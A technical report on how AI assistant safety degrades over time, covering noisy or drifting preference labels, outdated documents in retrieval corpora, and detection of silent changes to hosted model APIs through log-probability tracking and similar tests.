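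Afsharrad and colleagues also tested what they call systematic shift, moving labels one grade up or down with equal probability. A move of one grade never reverses a preference. Average accuracy stayed at about 84% even when they shifted every label. This shows that reward models can tolerate imprecise grades, but the test did not cover annotators who all drift in the same direction.

Na's classifiers were robust to random label flips, and LeanGuard lost only about 0.8 points of F1 for each additional 10% of corrupted labels. But Na did not test flips in a single direction or repeat the strict-threshold test on the corrupted versions, so these results do not show that LeanGuard would withstand increasingly lenient labels.

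The effect of wrong labels also depends on what the labels are about. Im and Li trained Llama-3.1-8B to agree or disagree with statements that express a given attitude, flipping 0–50% of the labels. Accuracy fell less for "willingness to make acausal trades" than for "desire to remove safety precautions". The model's internal representations of the two sides were 18.3 units apart for the trading statements and 5.1 for the safety ones. A developer can measure this separation in its own data before training, but two attitudes are too few to show that safety is generally harder to learn from noisy labels.

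Flipped labels can change how a trained model writes much more than they change its accuracy on pairs. Xu and colleagues also trained Pythia-1B on HH Golden, where the better and worse answers differ more clearly. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered its accuracy on pairs from 98.9% to 93.5% and its win rate from 87% to 34%. The win rate is the share of answers that another AI model preferred to those of the starting model. On UltraFeedback, however, the win rate was higher at 40% flips than at 10%, even though accuracy was near chance. Win rates may partly reflect qualities other than the preferences in the labels, so a safety test should also count specific faults.

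Two 2026 papers on tasks with checkable answers have results that are more compatible than their titles. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* reports measurable losses when 20–30% of labels are wrong, and it reports no safe threshold. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* reports that Qwen3 models came close to the clean baseline with 5% reward errors, but that with 40% errors the 8B model was 8.4 points below it late in training. Neither result transfers directly to harm labels, which developers cannot check automatically.

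Removing suspected errors from real data is another way to estimate their effect. In *SafeLens* (2026), filtering the training labels of a video safety classifier raised its average accuracy from 73.9% to 76.7%. The filter may also have discarded correct labels, so this gain measures the benefit of one cleaning method, not the full effect of the errors.

### What correction methods can and cannot repair

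Some training methods are designed to allow for label errors instead of removing them. Xu and colleagues' FA-DPO (Flipping-Aware Direct Preference Optimization) assumes that annotators have a true preference and that outside factors, such as distraction, sometimes flip the recorded choice. It estimates the probability of a flip for each item from the length of the answers, how predictable their wording is to the model, and how far apart their scores are. It trains the assistant with the flip formula given earlier, using a separate *e* for each item, and alternates between improving the assistant and improving the estimates.

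FA-DPO's gains were large with simulated flips. For Llama-3.1-8B, it ranked 78.8% of pairs correctly at 20% flips and 78.9% at 40%, compared with 73.9% and 65.0% for ordinary DPO. But the simulation suited the method, because the researchers generated flips from the same kinds of features that FA-DPO uses and flipped every pair whose calculated probability exceeded a threshold. They made the test harder by giving FA-DPO only the length features, but its estimates still had a correlation of 0.94 with the simulated probabilities. Real annotators are unlikely to be so predictable. FA-DPO also raised Pythia-1B's accuracy on UltraFeedback from 68.2% to 73.1% with no added flips, which is better evidence that it helps with ordinary data.

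Developers cannot rely on FA-DPO to correct a drift that all annotators share. Suppose only 26% of labels favour the safer of two answers. Annotators may prefer that answer 26% of the time and make no errors, or they might prefer it 90% of the time by January's standard, with 80% of the labels flipped. Both cases produce the same data, so the developer needs outside evidence, such as anchor items, to tell them apart.

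*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) describes Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), which tries to identify unreliable annotators rather than difficult items. The method assumes that each comparison has a true preference and that each annotator has a characteristic pattern of errors. It estimates the true preferences from the votes, uses them to estimate each annotator's errors, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize. RGPO drops comparisons it classifies as ties and gives more weight in training to those on which reliable annotators agree.

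Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on two datasets with two models and three training methods. It improved 32 of 36 win rates, and 15 of those improvements were statistically significant. With DPO on the MultiPref dataset, Llama-3-8B's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. The largest gains came with SimPO, a training method that had performed very badly on one of the datasets. RGPO also raised the share of MultiPref comparisons counted as ties from 12% to 29%. The disagreements in the data were real, not simulated by flipping labels, but the researchers used only helpfulness ratings and did not measure safety.

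RGPO could make shared drift worse. If annotators became lenient together, it would rate them as reliable because they still agree, and would give a lower score to a nurse who kept to January's standard. A developer could probably reduce this problem by holding the labels of anchor items at their true values in the calculation, so that RGPO estimates annotators' errors against an outside standard. RGPO also needs several labels per item.

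### Missing evidence from systems in use

The experiments above corrupt research datasets or clean existing ones. None follows a vendor's labels over months and measures how an assistant in public use changes as the labels get worse. Lambert notes that companies keep their training data private, so outsiders cannot check whether a model reflects the instructions its annotators received. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from public evidence how often annotator drift has made a released assistant less safe, or how far later training and other safeguards repaired the damage. A developer can learn more about its own system by adding known errors to its labels.

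### Adding known errors to one's own labels

1. Set aside a test set that clinicians have labelled, with several hundred borderline and severe harms, and never corrupt it.

2. Clean the training labels as far as the budget allows, and estimate the remaining error rate. If 5% of labels are already wrong and the developer flips a random 10%, the total is 14%, because some flips correct existing mistakes.

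3. Make copies with random errors at several rates, such as 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%. For comparisons, the usual procedure is to choose a fixed share of pairs at random and swap the preferred and rejected answers, as in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026).

4. Make further copies with directional errors. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) sets separate rates for wrongly positive and wrongly negative rewards. The developer can likewise mark 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of borderline harms safe and leave all other labels alone. For comparisons, it can follow *ABC-Align* (2026), which adds a bias of adjustable strength to the true scoring rule and uses the result to label pairs. A bonus for reassuring answers would be one such bias.

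5. Train a model on every copy with identical settings, and repeat each condition at least three times with a new random draw. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (2025) explains why one draw is not enough: models with similar average accuracy can make mistakes on different people.

6. Count missed harms and blocked safe answers separately for each type of case. Test the classifier once with its old threshold and once with a threshold chosen from the corrupted labels. For a reward model, train a policy as well and examine its answers.

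With four rates of each kind, one clean condition and three repeats, this takes 27 training runs, which is affordable for a small classifier like LeanGuard. Training 27 assistants would cost far more, so a developer might test the reward model under every condition but train policies only on the clean data and the two or three most worrying copies.

Suppose the invented developer finds that random errors in 10% of labels raise the share of harms the classifier misses from 5% to 6%, but that marking 60% of borderline harms as safe raises it to 20%. Its monthly audit of general label quality would then be a poor measure of the classifier's safety, since the more damaging errors make up less than 2% of all labels. The developer would do better to spend more on borderline anchor items and to correct the annotators well before they mark half of the borderline harms as safe.

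## Finding and replacing outdated documents in a retrieval corpus

Better labels do nothing for an assistant that takes its facts from an old leaflet in its retrieval corpus.

### How an old passage reaches an answer

Suppose the leaflet in the earlier invented health assistant example is outdated because the regulator lowered the maximum dose from eight tablets a day to six. The publisher updates its web page, but nobody tells the developer, so the stored copy still says eight.

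When a user asks how many tablets are safe, the software looks for passages with a similar meaning. It uses an embedding model, which converts a text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software embeds every stored passage in advance, embeds the question when it arrives, and fetches the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. The old leaflet covers the right drug and subject, so it ranks near the top, and the assistant repeats its figure of eight tablets.

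Nothing in this process checks whether the leaflet still applies. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". Both versions are almost equally similar to a question about the policy, so the old one may still rank first after the developer adds the new one.

Many systems add a re-ranker, a second model that reads the question alongside each retrieved passage and reorders the passages. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 re-rankers on questions about facts that had changed. Each question came with one correct passage and 50 wrong ones, all timestamped. Of the wrong passages that re-rankers placed above the correct one, 85–98% were outdated, and the rest were current but lacked the answer. An and colleagues conclude that re-rankers favour older, more detailed text. The percentages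 also depend on how many of the 50 wrong passages were outdated, so they somewhat overstate this preference.

### Related faults in the index and its sources

*GVD* (2026), a paper on cleaning up document repositories, describes how they fill up with several versions of each document as people revise and re-upload them. Archives also keep old versions, and *ContextNest* (2026) warns that software that indexes everything in storage may return superseded versions alongside current ones.

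Sometimes the newer document is in the index but the system doesn't retrieve it. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) describes a collection of 2,300 documents that includes a report of a security flaw and a release note announcing the fix. The note mentions a "release" and a version number but shares few words with a question about the flaw. It ranked 420th, and the system answered that no fix existed. A health assistant could miss a recall notice in the same way if the notice lists only batch numbers.

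Deletion can also go wrong, though the database itself is at fault less often than one might expect. *Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) reports that vector databases, which store embeddings, typically mark a record as deleted but leave its data on disk, which is mainly a privacy problem. *Ghost Echoes* (Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues, 2026) found that the databases it tested correctly left deleted records out of search results. If a deleted leaflet keeps turning up in answers, the developer should first look for a second copy under another name, or a nightly script that imports the file again.

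Sources can also become unavailable. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tried to archive 87 official medical pages automatically for *Stale-Document Poisoning*, but 48 were unavailable or blocked the software. A script that retains the last good copy after a failed download will keep serving that copy indefinitely.

An index also depends on the model that made its embeddings, because software cannot meaningfully compare lists of numbers from different models. If the developer embeds new documents with a new model but still embeds questions with the old one, searches may never return the corrected leaflet while still returning the outdated one.

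An assistant that searches the open web has less control over its sources, even if the search service stays the same. The benchmark in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measures how two kinds of unreliable page affect answers: old claims republished under a new date, and recent fabrications. It does not measure whether the web is getting worse, so a developer has to monitor the mix of sites its own assistant cites.

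### The HoH benchmark

The most detailed measurements of the damage from outdated documents come from *HoH* ("How Outdated information Harms Retrieval-Augmented Generation"), which Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) presented at ACL, a computational linguistics conference.

The outdated evidence came from real edits to Wikipedia. Software compared monthly copies of each article, beginning with June and July 2024, and picked out sentences that had changed. Simple rules removed edits that clearly did not change a fact. A small language model, trained on 2,000 sentence pairs that three people had checked, then classified the remaining edits with 96.8% accuracy. For each factual change, a larger model wrote a question with a current answer and an outdated one, and the two versions of the sentence served as evidence. The resulting dataset has 96,124 questions and 219,463 documents, with old and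 new versions of the articles indexed together.

Ouyang and colleagues drew 10,000 questions across ten topic clusters for their experiments. They tested a keyword search engine, two embedding models (BGE-Base and BGE-M3) and a re-ranker. Three language models wrote the answers: Llama-3.1-70B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The prompt included today's date, each document's date and an instruction to prioritise the most current information.

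The search engine returned a correct passage in its top five results for 87.1% of questions and an outdated one for 88.4%. Scoring older documents lower reduced the share of questions with an outdated passage to 49.5%, but it also reduced the share with a correct one to 70.2%. The embedding models found a correct passage for 70–78% of questions and an outdated one for 53–57%, depending on the model and whether the re-ranker was on. The setups that found correct passages more often also found outdated ones more often.

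To measure the effect on answers, the researchers gave the models fixed sets of passages. The table compares two sets of three passages. One set contains the correct passage and two on a similar subject that lack the answer. The other has an outdated passage in place of one of those two.

| Model | Correct answers: no outdated passage | Correct answers: one outdated passage | Harmful answers: no outdated passage | Harmful answers: one outdated passage |
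|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.0% | 81.1% | 4.3% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.4% | 66.9% | 4.9% | 18.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.2% | 54.5% | 4.1% | 19.9% |

One outdated passage lowered accuracy by 12 points for the largest model and about 23 points for the smaller ones, and it made harmful answers three to five times as common. "Harmful" means incorrect or misleading, so a response of "I don't know" does not count. Most of the questions are unrelated to safety.

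The order of the passages also affected how often models gave harmful answers, and the better order depended on the model. Llama-3.1-70B gave a harmful answer 8.9% of the time with the newest passage first and 19.5% with the oldest first. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rates were 34.7% with the newest first and 11.7% with the oldest first.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether the models could identify which passages were current. Qwen2.5-7B correctly identified only 41.3% of outdated passages, and Llama-3.1-8B identified 58.5%. Llama-3.1-70B gave harmful answers 4.2% of the time when it classified both the old and the new passage correctly, but 35.9% of the time when it identified the old passage as outdated but failed to identify the new one as current.

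HoH is easier than real retrieval in one respect because, as Hu and colleagues point out, nearly all its misleading passages predate the correct one, so a model that picks the newest document will do well. It is also artificial because the outdated passages are earlier versions of the same article and share most of its wording. The three models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to how today's assistants behave.

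### When the answer is missing

*RARE* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested altered documents and passages retrieved by three embedding models. The documents were altered in two ways, by deleting the answer and by rewording the text through translation into another language and back. Although the paper's 48,322 questions come from recent reports on finance, economics and policy, it did not test outdated documents.

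Their definition of robustness is still useful. A model that can answer correctly without the documents should do so whatever they contain. Otherwise, it should use the documents if they contain the answer, and respond that it cannot tell if they don't. Across nine models, scores for handling altered documents ranged from 0.36 to 0.51 out of 1, and larger models did not always do better. Part of the shortfall may come from the scoring, which accepted an answer only if it contained the expected text or was very similar to it.

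These scores are weak evidence of how a model handles outdated leaflets. A careful model can detect that an answer is missing and decline to respond, but an outdated leaflet still gives a complete answer that was once correct, so there is no gap to detect.

### Tests with newer models

Ahmed and colleagues tested what happens when retrieval returns only the outdated document. They collected 317 real reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy, and counted how often one outdated statement changed an answer the model had got right on its own. This happened with 74 of the 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had got right.

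In the main tests, the document was a single line with the heading "Most current retrieved documentation", and the prompt told the model to follow it over prior knowledge. GPT-5.5 probably got the same prompt, and if so, its result partly measures how readily it follows instructions. With a neutral heading and no such instruction, outdated medical statements overturned 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers and 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's. Adding only the instruction raised those rates to 66% and 75%. Many developers tell their assistants to rely on the retrieved text because this discourages fabrication, but the same instruction makes old documents more dangerous.

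Dates in the prompt barely helped. For 50 reversals, Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old document twice, changing only the date of the question, so that the document was valid the first time and superseded the second. Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in 6 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 7. When the prompt also stated when the old advice stopped applying, they switched in 50 and 47 cases respectively. The poor result with dates is partly reasonable, since a document from 2019 may well still be correct in 2026, so a model needs the date on which the advice expired.

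Recognising old advice did not stop a model from using it. In a separate prompt, Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical statements as superseded, along with 39 of the 87 current ones. It still gave a wrong or unclear answer to 35 of 53 questions when given the outdated statement and instructed to follow it.

Current models do much better when they can see both versions of a document. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on two dated revisions of a Wikipedia page, each with a second date showing when software had collected it. Swapping the collection dates should not change the answer, because downloading an old page today does not make its contents new. But when the older revision had the collection date that matched the question, the accuracy of five open models fell by 38–51 points. Telling them to ignore collection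 dates did not fix this. For GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the change was at most 2.3 points and could have been chance.

Conflicts between pages on the open web remain harder to resolve. Hu and colleagues gave models a search tool and asked them about fast-changing facts. GPT-5.4 did best, answering 70.1% of the questions correctly. When the two strongest models failed, it was usually because conflicting pages misled them, even though they had retrieved everything they needed or could answer correctly from the right pages alone.

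For the health assistant, the main concern is still a search that returns only an old leaflet, because a model can notice a conflict between two editions only if the search returns both.

### Why an answer that matches its source can be wrong

Developers often have a second model check that each answer agrees with the retrieved passages. This catches invented facts but passes an answer that repeats an outdated dose limit. If the assistant gives the new limit instead, the check rejects the correct answer because it contradicts the source.

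The checker needs evidence from outside the old document. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) studied one way to supply it, using internet standards, whose publisher records which document replaced which. Given a correct record, four models acting as checkers caught nearly every answer that cited a replaced standard. Looking up the standard in the record does the same without a model.

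The difficulty is that real records have gaps. Shah and colleagues deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it wrongly listed 24 replaced standards as in force. The checkers could also read summaries of the old and new standards, and they caught more errors from these alone than with the faulty record beside them:

| Checker | Caught from the two texts alone | Caught with the faulty record |
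|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Warning the checkers that the record was incomplete led the first three to catch most of the outdated documents they had been missing. But it also brought back false alarms about older standards that a newer standard had amended but not replaced. A developer with an incomplete register should therefore run the lookup separately and have the model compare the texts without seeing the lookup's result.

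### How quickly a corpus ages

Suppose 2% of the documents that are still correct go out of date each month, and the developer refreshes none of them. After *m* months, the outdated share is 1 − 0.98ᵐ. If an answer draws on five documents, and each has that same chance of being outdated, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is outdated is 1 − 0.98⁵ᵐ.

| Months without a refresh | Outdated documents | Answers drawing on at least one |
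|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 9.6% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 26% |
| 6 | 11.4% | 45% |
| 12 | 21.5% | 70% |

After a year, about 10,800 of the hypothetical developer's 50,000 documents are outdated, and 70% of answers draw on at least one of them. Such an answer can still be correct, because the outdated sentence may have nothing to do with the question.

The 70% figure also depends on passages going out of date independently, which they don't in real retrieval. The five passages behind an answer are usually about the same subject, so one new guideline can make several of them outdated at once. If all five always went out of date together, the chance of at least one being outdated would be only 21.5%. But the affected answers would then have no current passage to contradict the old ones, which is worse for the user.

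Some documents also come up far more often than others. In *When the Bill Falls*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fetched the top 50 passages for each of a large set of queries on a million-passage collection. If every passage had been equally likely to appear, the queries would have reached 29.5% of the collection, but they reached only 25–27%. Real users repeat popular questions, so a live assistant probably relies on fewer documents still. If those are leaflets for common medicines, and 4% of them go out of date each month, the chance after a year rises from 70% to 91%, assuming independence again. The developer can replace this guesswork with a count from its own logs.

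### Four checks for freshness

| Check | Main cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Age limits by document type | Staff time to review documents that reach the limit | Documents that change before the limit |
| Comparison with the live source | Downloads, and review of changed pages | Blocked pages, new addresses, sources that are themselves outdated |
| Test questions with changed answers | Expert time to write and update questions | Changes that nobody has listed |
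| Logs of the age of retrieved passages | A little storage and an accurate date for each document | Recent documents that are wrong, old ones that are right |

An age limit is the easiest rule to set but among the most laborious to follow. If the developer reviews and updates every document once a year, spread evenly over the months, about 11% of the corpus will be outdated at any moment. Doing this every three months lowers the share to 3%, and monthly to 1%. At five minutes a document, one review of the whole corpus takes about 4,200 hours, and after a year 78% of the documents will need no change. Limits should therefore differ by document type. Suppose 5,000 medicine leaflets account for half of all changes. Each monthly review of these would take about 420 hours, while pages on anatomy can go years without review.

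Comparing stored copies with the live source finds changes sooner and needs less staff time, since people read only what has changed. If the text of 3,000 pages changes in a month, reading them all takes 250 hours. If only 1,000 of those pages contain new facts, a filter like the one in HoH, which separates new facts from new wording, might cut the reading to about 83 hours. The HoH filter was trained on Wikipedia, so the developer would have to test its own filter on medical text. A failed download should raise an alert instead of counting as "no change". The script also needs the publisher's list of new editions, because a new edition may appear at a new address.

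Test questions check the whole path from source to answer. The developer could draw 200 recent changes at random from the regulator's notices and ask the assistant about each, first with retrieval on and then with it off. If the answer is wrong with retrieval and right without it, a retrieved document probably caused the error. If 20 of the 200 answers with retrieval on give the old fact, the estimated rate of outdated answers is 10%, plus or minus about four percentage points. The people who maintain the corpus should not see the questions, or they will fix those documents first and the test will underestimate the error rate. The set also needs questions whose answers have not changed, to detect repairs that introduce new errors. The stored answers will also go out of date.

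Developers can use logs to find which old documents people are reading. For every answer, the software records when someone last confirmed each passage, not when a script last fetched it. If a few hundred documents supply half of all retrieved passages, the developer should review them first. *Which Code Changes Need Re-embedding?* (2026) compares prioritizing software code by how often it is retrieved with other methods, such as starting with the newest edits or with files that have often changed in substance.

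For most corpora, comparison with the live source should be the main way to find outdated documents. Age limits are most useful for pages that a script cannot reach.

### Repairs and their risks

Replacing a document means adding the new text, embedding it, and removing the old version and all its copies. If the new text is not ready, removing the old version first is usually safer than leaving it in place. In HoH, models that received neither a current nor an outdated passage tended to answer "I don't know", while those that received only an outdated one often gave a confident wrong answer. After the removal, the search may return a worse document about the same drug, so someone should check the new top result.

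Marking document versions is more reliable than expecting the search to tell them apart. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (2026) describes a working system that links each superseded document to its replacement and removes superseded documents before ranking. When a new edition arrives, the developer updates one link and does not have to embed the old versions again. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* cites a similar system, VersionRAG, that answered 90% of questions about document versions correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval. However, if a link is missing, such a system still treats the old document as current. If old versions must stay searchable, the developer can put the expiry date in the text the model reads, as in Ahmed and colleagues' experiment.

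Some people still need the old rule. *TimelyRAG* (2026) includes policies under which students who enrolled before 2021 follow the earlier graduation requirements. Similarly, a patient partway through a course of vaccinations might have to finish on the earlier schedule. If a filter always removed the old version, these people would get the wrong answer.

Preferring newer documents often makes retrieval worse. An and colleagues tested TempRALM, a method that adds recency to the ranking score. On a ranking measure with a maximum of 100, TempRALM raised the score for changing facts from 62 to 78 but lowered the score for other questions from 61 to 40. Giving the re-ranker better instructions also achieved 78 for changing facts, without that loss. Ahmed and colleagues found that a re-ranker that favoured recent documents cut the share of overturned answers by 5–10 percentage points when the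 dates were accurate. When the dates were wrong, it never chose the current document.

The newest source may be less reliable than an older one, even when the dates are accurate. If sources are ranked by date, a blog post from last week that misquotes a drug's dose would outrank the regulator's page from last year. The developer can avoid this by ranking publishers by how much it trusts them, and using dates only to choose between editions of the same document from the same publisher.

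An index with mixed embeddings needs a full rebuild. To save computing, Vejendla (2025), in *Drift-Adapter*, proposes a small model that translates new embeddings of questions into the old format, and reports that it keeps 95–99% of a full rebuild's recall, the share of relevant documents that the search finds. Zhao and colleagues got much worse results with other models. In one typical upgrade, the old model already had 94.7% of the new model's recall, while the best of five kinds of translator reached only 64%, so keeping the old model would have worked better than upgrading with a translator. A rebuild takes days of computing for hundreds of millions of documents but is a small job for 50,000. The developer can build the new index alongside the old one, compare their results on the test questions, and then switch.

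After any of these repairs, the developer should search the index for the old fact, such as "eight tablets" next to the drug's name. This finds copies that the version links missed, including those in other documents that quote the leaflet.

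## Detecting changes in a hosted model

The answers of an assistant that runs on a hosted model can change even when its corpus is up to date, because the provider can change the model and the software around it. From here on, this report assumes that the invented health assistant runs on a hosted model.

### What can change behind a fixed name

The largest changes are to the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A provider may retrain a model to close a gap in its safety rules, or send requests to a different model. In January 2026 Together AI, which hosts other companies' models, redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which is twice the size. Chauvin, in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, calls the switch silent apart from a public announcement, so customers could easily have missed it.

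A provider can also keep the weights but store them less precisely, for example in 8 bits each instead of 16. This change, called quantization, makes a model cheaper to run and slightly alters its output.

Many providers add a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the user's text. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, found that GPT-5 gave the current date even when his own system prompt did not mention it. In the forum post *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a developer describes telling a dated version of GPT-5 mini to behave as though it were 6 February 2026. The model gave the date as 12 February. A health assistant that works out whether a vaccination is overdue could therefore fail a test on one day and pass the same test on another, even though the model's weights had not changed.

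Separate filters may block a request before the model receives it, or an answer before the user does. The inference software and hardware also matter, because small differences in rounding can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely. Bugs in this infrastructure degraded some of Anthropic's Claude models for weeks in 2025 (see the later section on tracing causes). Outsiders can rarely confirm such changes, but Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) report an exception in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*. In December 2025 their monitor flagged a change in a model hosted by Parasail, and the company confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed.

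### Aliases and pinned versions

Customers choose a model by name, which may be an alias or a pinned version. An alias, such as "gpt-4o", is a general name that the provider can point at a newer model. A pinned version, such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", is a dated version that the provider presents as unchanging. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) treats using only the alias as a software defect.

A model's name does not always show whether it is pinned to one version or is an alias that can move to a newer one. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the latest dated version, but "claude-sonnet-4-6" is pinned, because Anthropic dropped dates from its names with that generation. Google offers aliases that always move to its newest stable model, according to its *model versions* page.

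Pinning a model version does not prevent every change in its behavior. Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind a pinned name, but it may change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which turns the model's probabilities into words. It says such an update is the most likely cause if a stable model starts to behave differently. In June 2025 an OpenAI research manager quoted by Willison (2025) wrote that the company never silently changes models in its API, the interface through which software reaches them. He made an exception for one alias, chatgpt-4o-latest. Even if providers keep these promises, a customer with a pinned version needs to watch for changes in the filters and the system prompt.

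### The 2023 comparison of GPT-4

The best-known study of change in a hosted model is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, in which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the paper's first version, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable.

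The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the test measured behaviour rather than ability. Every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. The code failed mostly because the June version wrapped it in formatting marks, which the test did not remove. A later edition added numbers that were not prime, and the score fell less, from 84% to 51%.

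The critics were right about ability, but changes in behaviour can still break a customer's system. Software that ran GPT-4's code directly would have stopped working in June. The share of sensitive questions that GPT-4 answered also fell from 21% to 5%, which matters to anyone who relies on its refusals. However, OpenAI had given the two versions different names, so the study is not evidence of a hidden change. No one can repeat the study now, because OpenAI shut down the March version on 26 March 2026 and scheduled the June version to follow on 23 October, according to its *Deprecations* page.

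### How log-probability tracking works

Detecting whether a model has changed is much cheaper than detecting whether it has become worse. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, describes a method that detects only whether a model has changed.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each one, it calculates a probability for every token it could write. Some providers return the log-probabilities (the natural logarithms of the probabilities) of the most likely tokens. A probability of 61%, for example, has a log-probability of about −0.5.

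The developer sends the same short prompt every hour, just the letter "x", and asks for a single token. The provider returns log-probabilities for the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. These vary a little between identical requests, because the requests may run on different machines or alongside other customers' requests. The method therefore averages each token's log-probability over a period and compares two periods:

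*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

Here *n* is the number of different tokens that appear in either period, and *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the averages for token *i* in the first and second periods. If a response omits one of these tokens, the method gives that token the lowest log-probability in the response, since its real value cannot be higher.

Suppose there are only two tokens and three requests in each period:

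| Token | First period | Average | Second period | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | −0.48, −0.50, −0.52 | −0.50 | −0.68, −0.70, −0.72 | −0.70 |
| "It" | −1.15, −1.20, −1.25 | −1.20 | −0.85, −0.90, −0.95 | −0.90 |

The averages differ by 0.20 and 0.30, so *S* is 0.25. The probability of "The" has fallen from 61% to 50%, but it is still the most likely token, so someone who saw only the top token would not notice the change.

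A permutation test checks whether an *S* of 0.25 could be due to chance. It pools the six responses, splits them into two groups of three in other ways, and recalculates *S* each time. If the model has not changed, the real split should not stand out from the others. The p-value is the share of splits that give an *S* at least as large as the real one. Six responses can be split in 20 ways, and only the real split and its mirror image reach 0.25, so the p-value is 2/20, or 10%. With three requests per period, the p-value can therefore never fall below the usual 5% threshold. With ten per period, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.001%, and the software uses a random sample of splits because there are too many to list.

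### Results in the laboratory and on live services

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small models by training them slightly more, deleting some weights or adding noise. The detection score in the table is the chance that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Detection score | 95% interval | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
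|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from a standard benchmark | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing (explained below) | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap, so the clear advantage over the benchmark is lower cost. The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and one round of prompts an hour. Each comparison in the experiment used ten rounds from each side, so at one round an hour a developer would wait about ten hours after a change to collect enough responses.

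The researchers then monitored 189 live endpoints (each one model as served by one provider) hourly for more than four months. They compared each run of 24 responses with the next, and reported a change only if *S* exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The example above, with an *S* of 0.25, would not have counted, so they probably missed many small changes.

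Monitoring revealed 37 suspected changes, at 29 endpoints and seven of the ten providers. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, partly because most of the endpoints served such models. OpenAI, xAI and Azure together account for the other three changes and about a quarter of the monitoring time. If all their endpoints served closed models, open-weight endpoints changed about four times as often as closed ones.

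OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no change in a combined 6.9 years of monitoring. The average rate for all providers would have produced about six changes in that time. OpenAI's true rate could still be as high as about 0.4 changes per endpoint a year. Azure's copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o did show a change, so a customer cannot assume that two hosts of the same model are equally stable.

Nobody outside the providers knows which of the 37 changes were real. The researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius would not share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 was probably harmless, because at the provider Chutes the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same.

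A bigger limit is that many endpoints don't return log-probabilities. Of the 710 endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 164 (23%) returned them. Providers can also withdraw them. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer describes requests for log-probabilities that had worked on GPT-5.2 and then began to fail.

### Methods that need only the model's answers

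*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method for endpoints that return only text. It relies on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses among likely tokens. At temperature 0, the model should always choose the most likely token, but for a few prompts two tokens are almost exactly tied, and rounding determines which one appears. A small change to the model usually breaks the tie, and the same token then appears every time.

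The developer finds these prompts, which the researchers call border inputs, by sending many very short texts three times each and keeping those that don't get the same answer every time. The developer then sends five of them 50 times each as a reference, and three times each at every later check. If each prompt is an even tie between two tokens, all three answers to one prompt will match by chance a quarter of the time. All five prompts will have matching answers in only about one in 1,000 checks.

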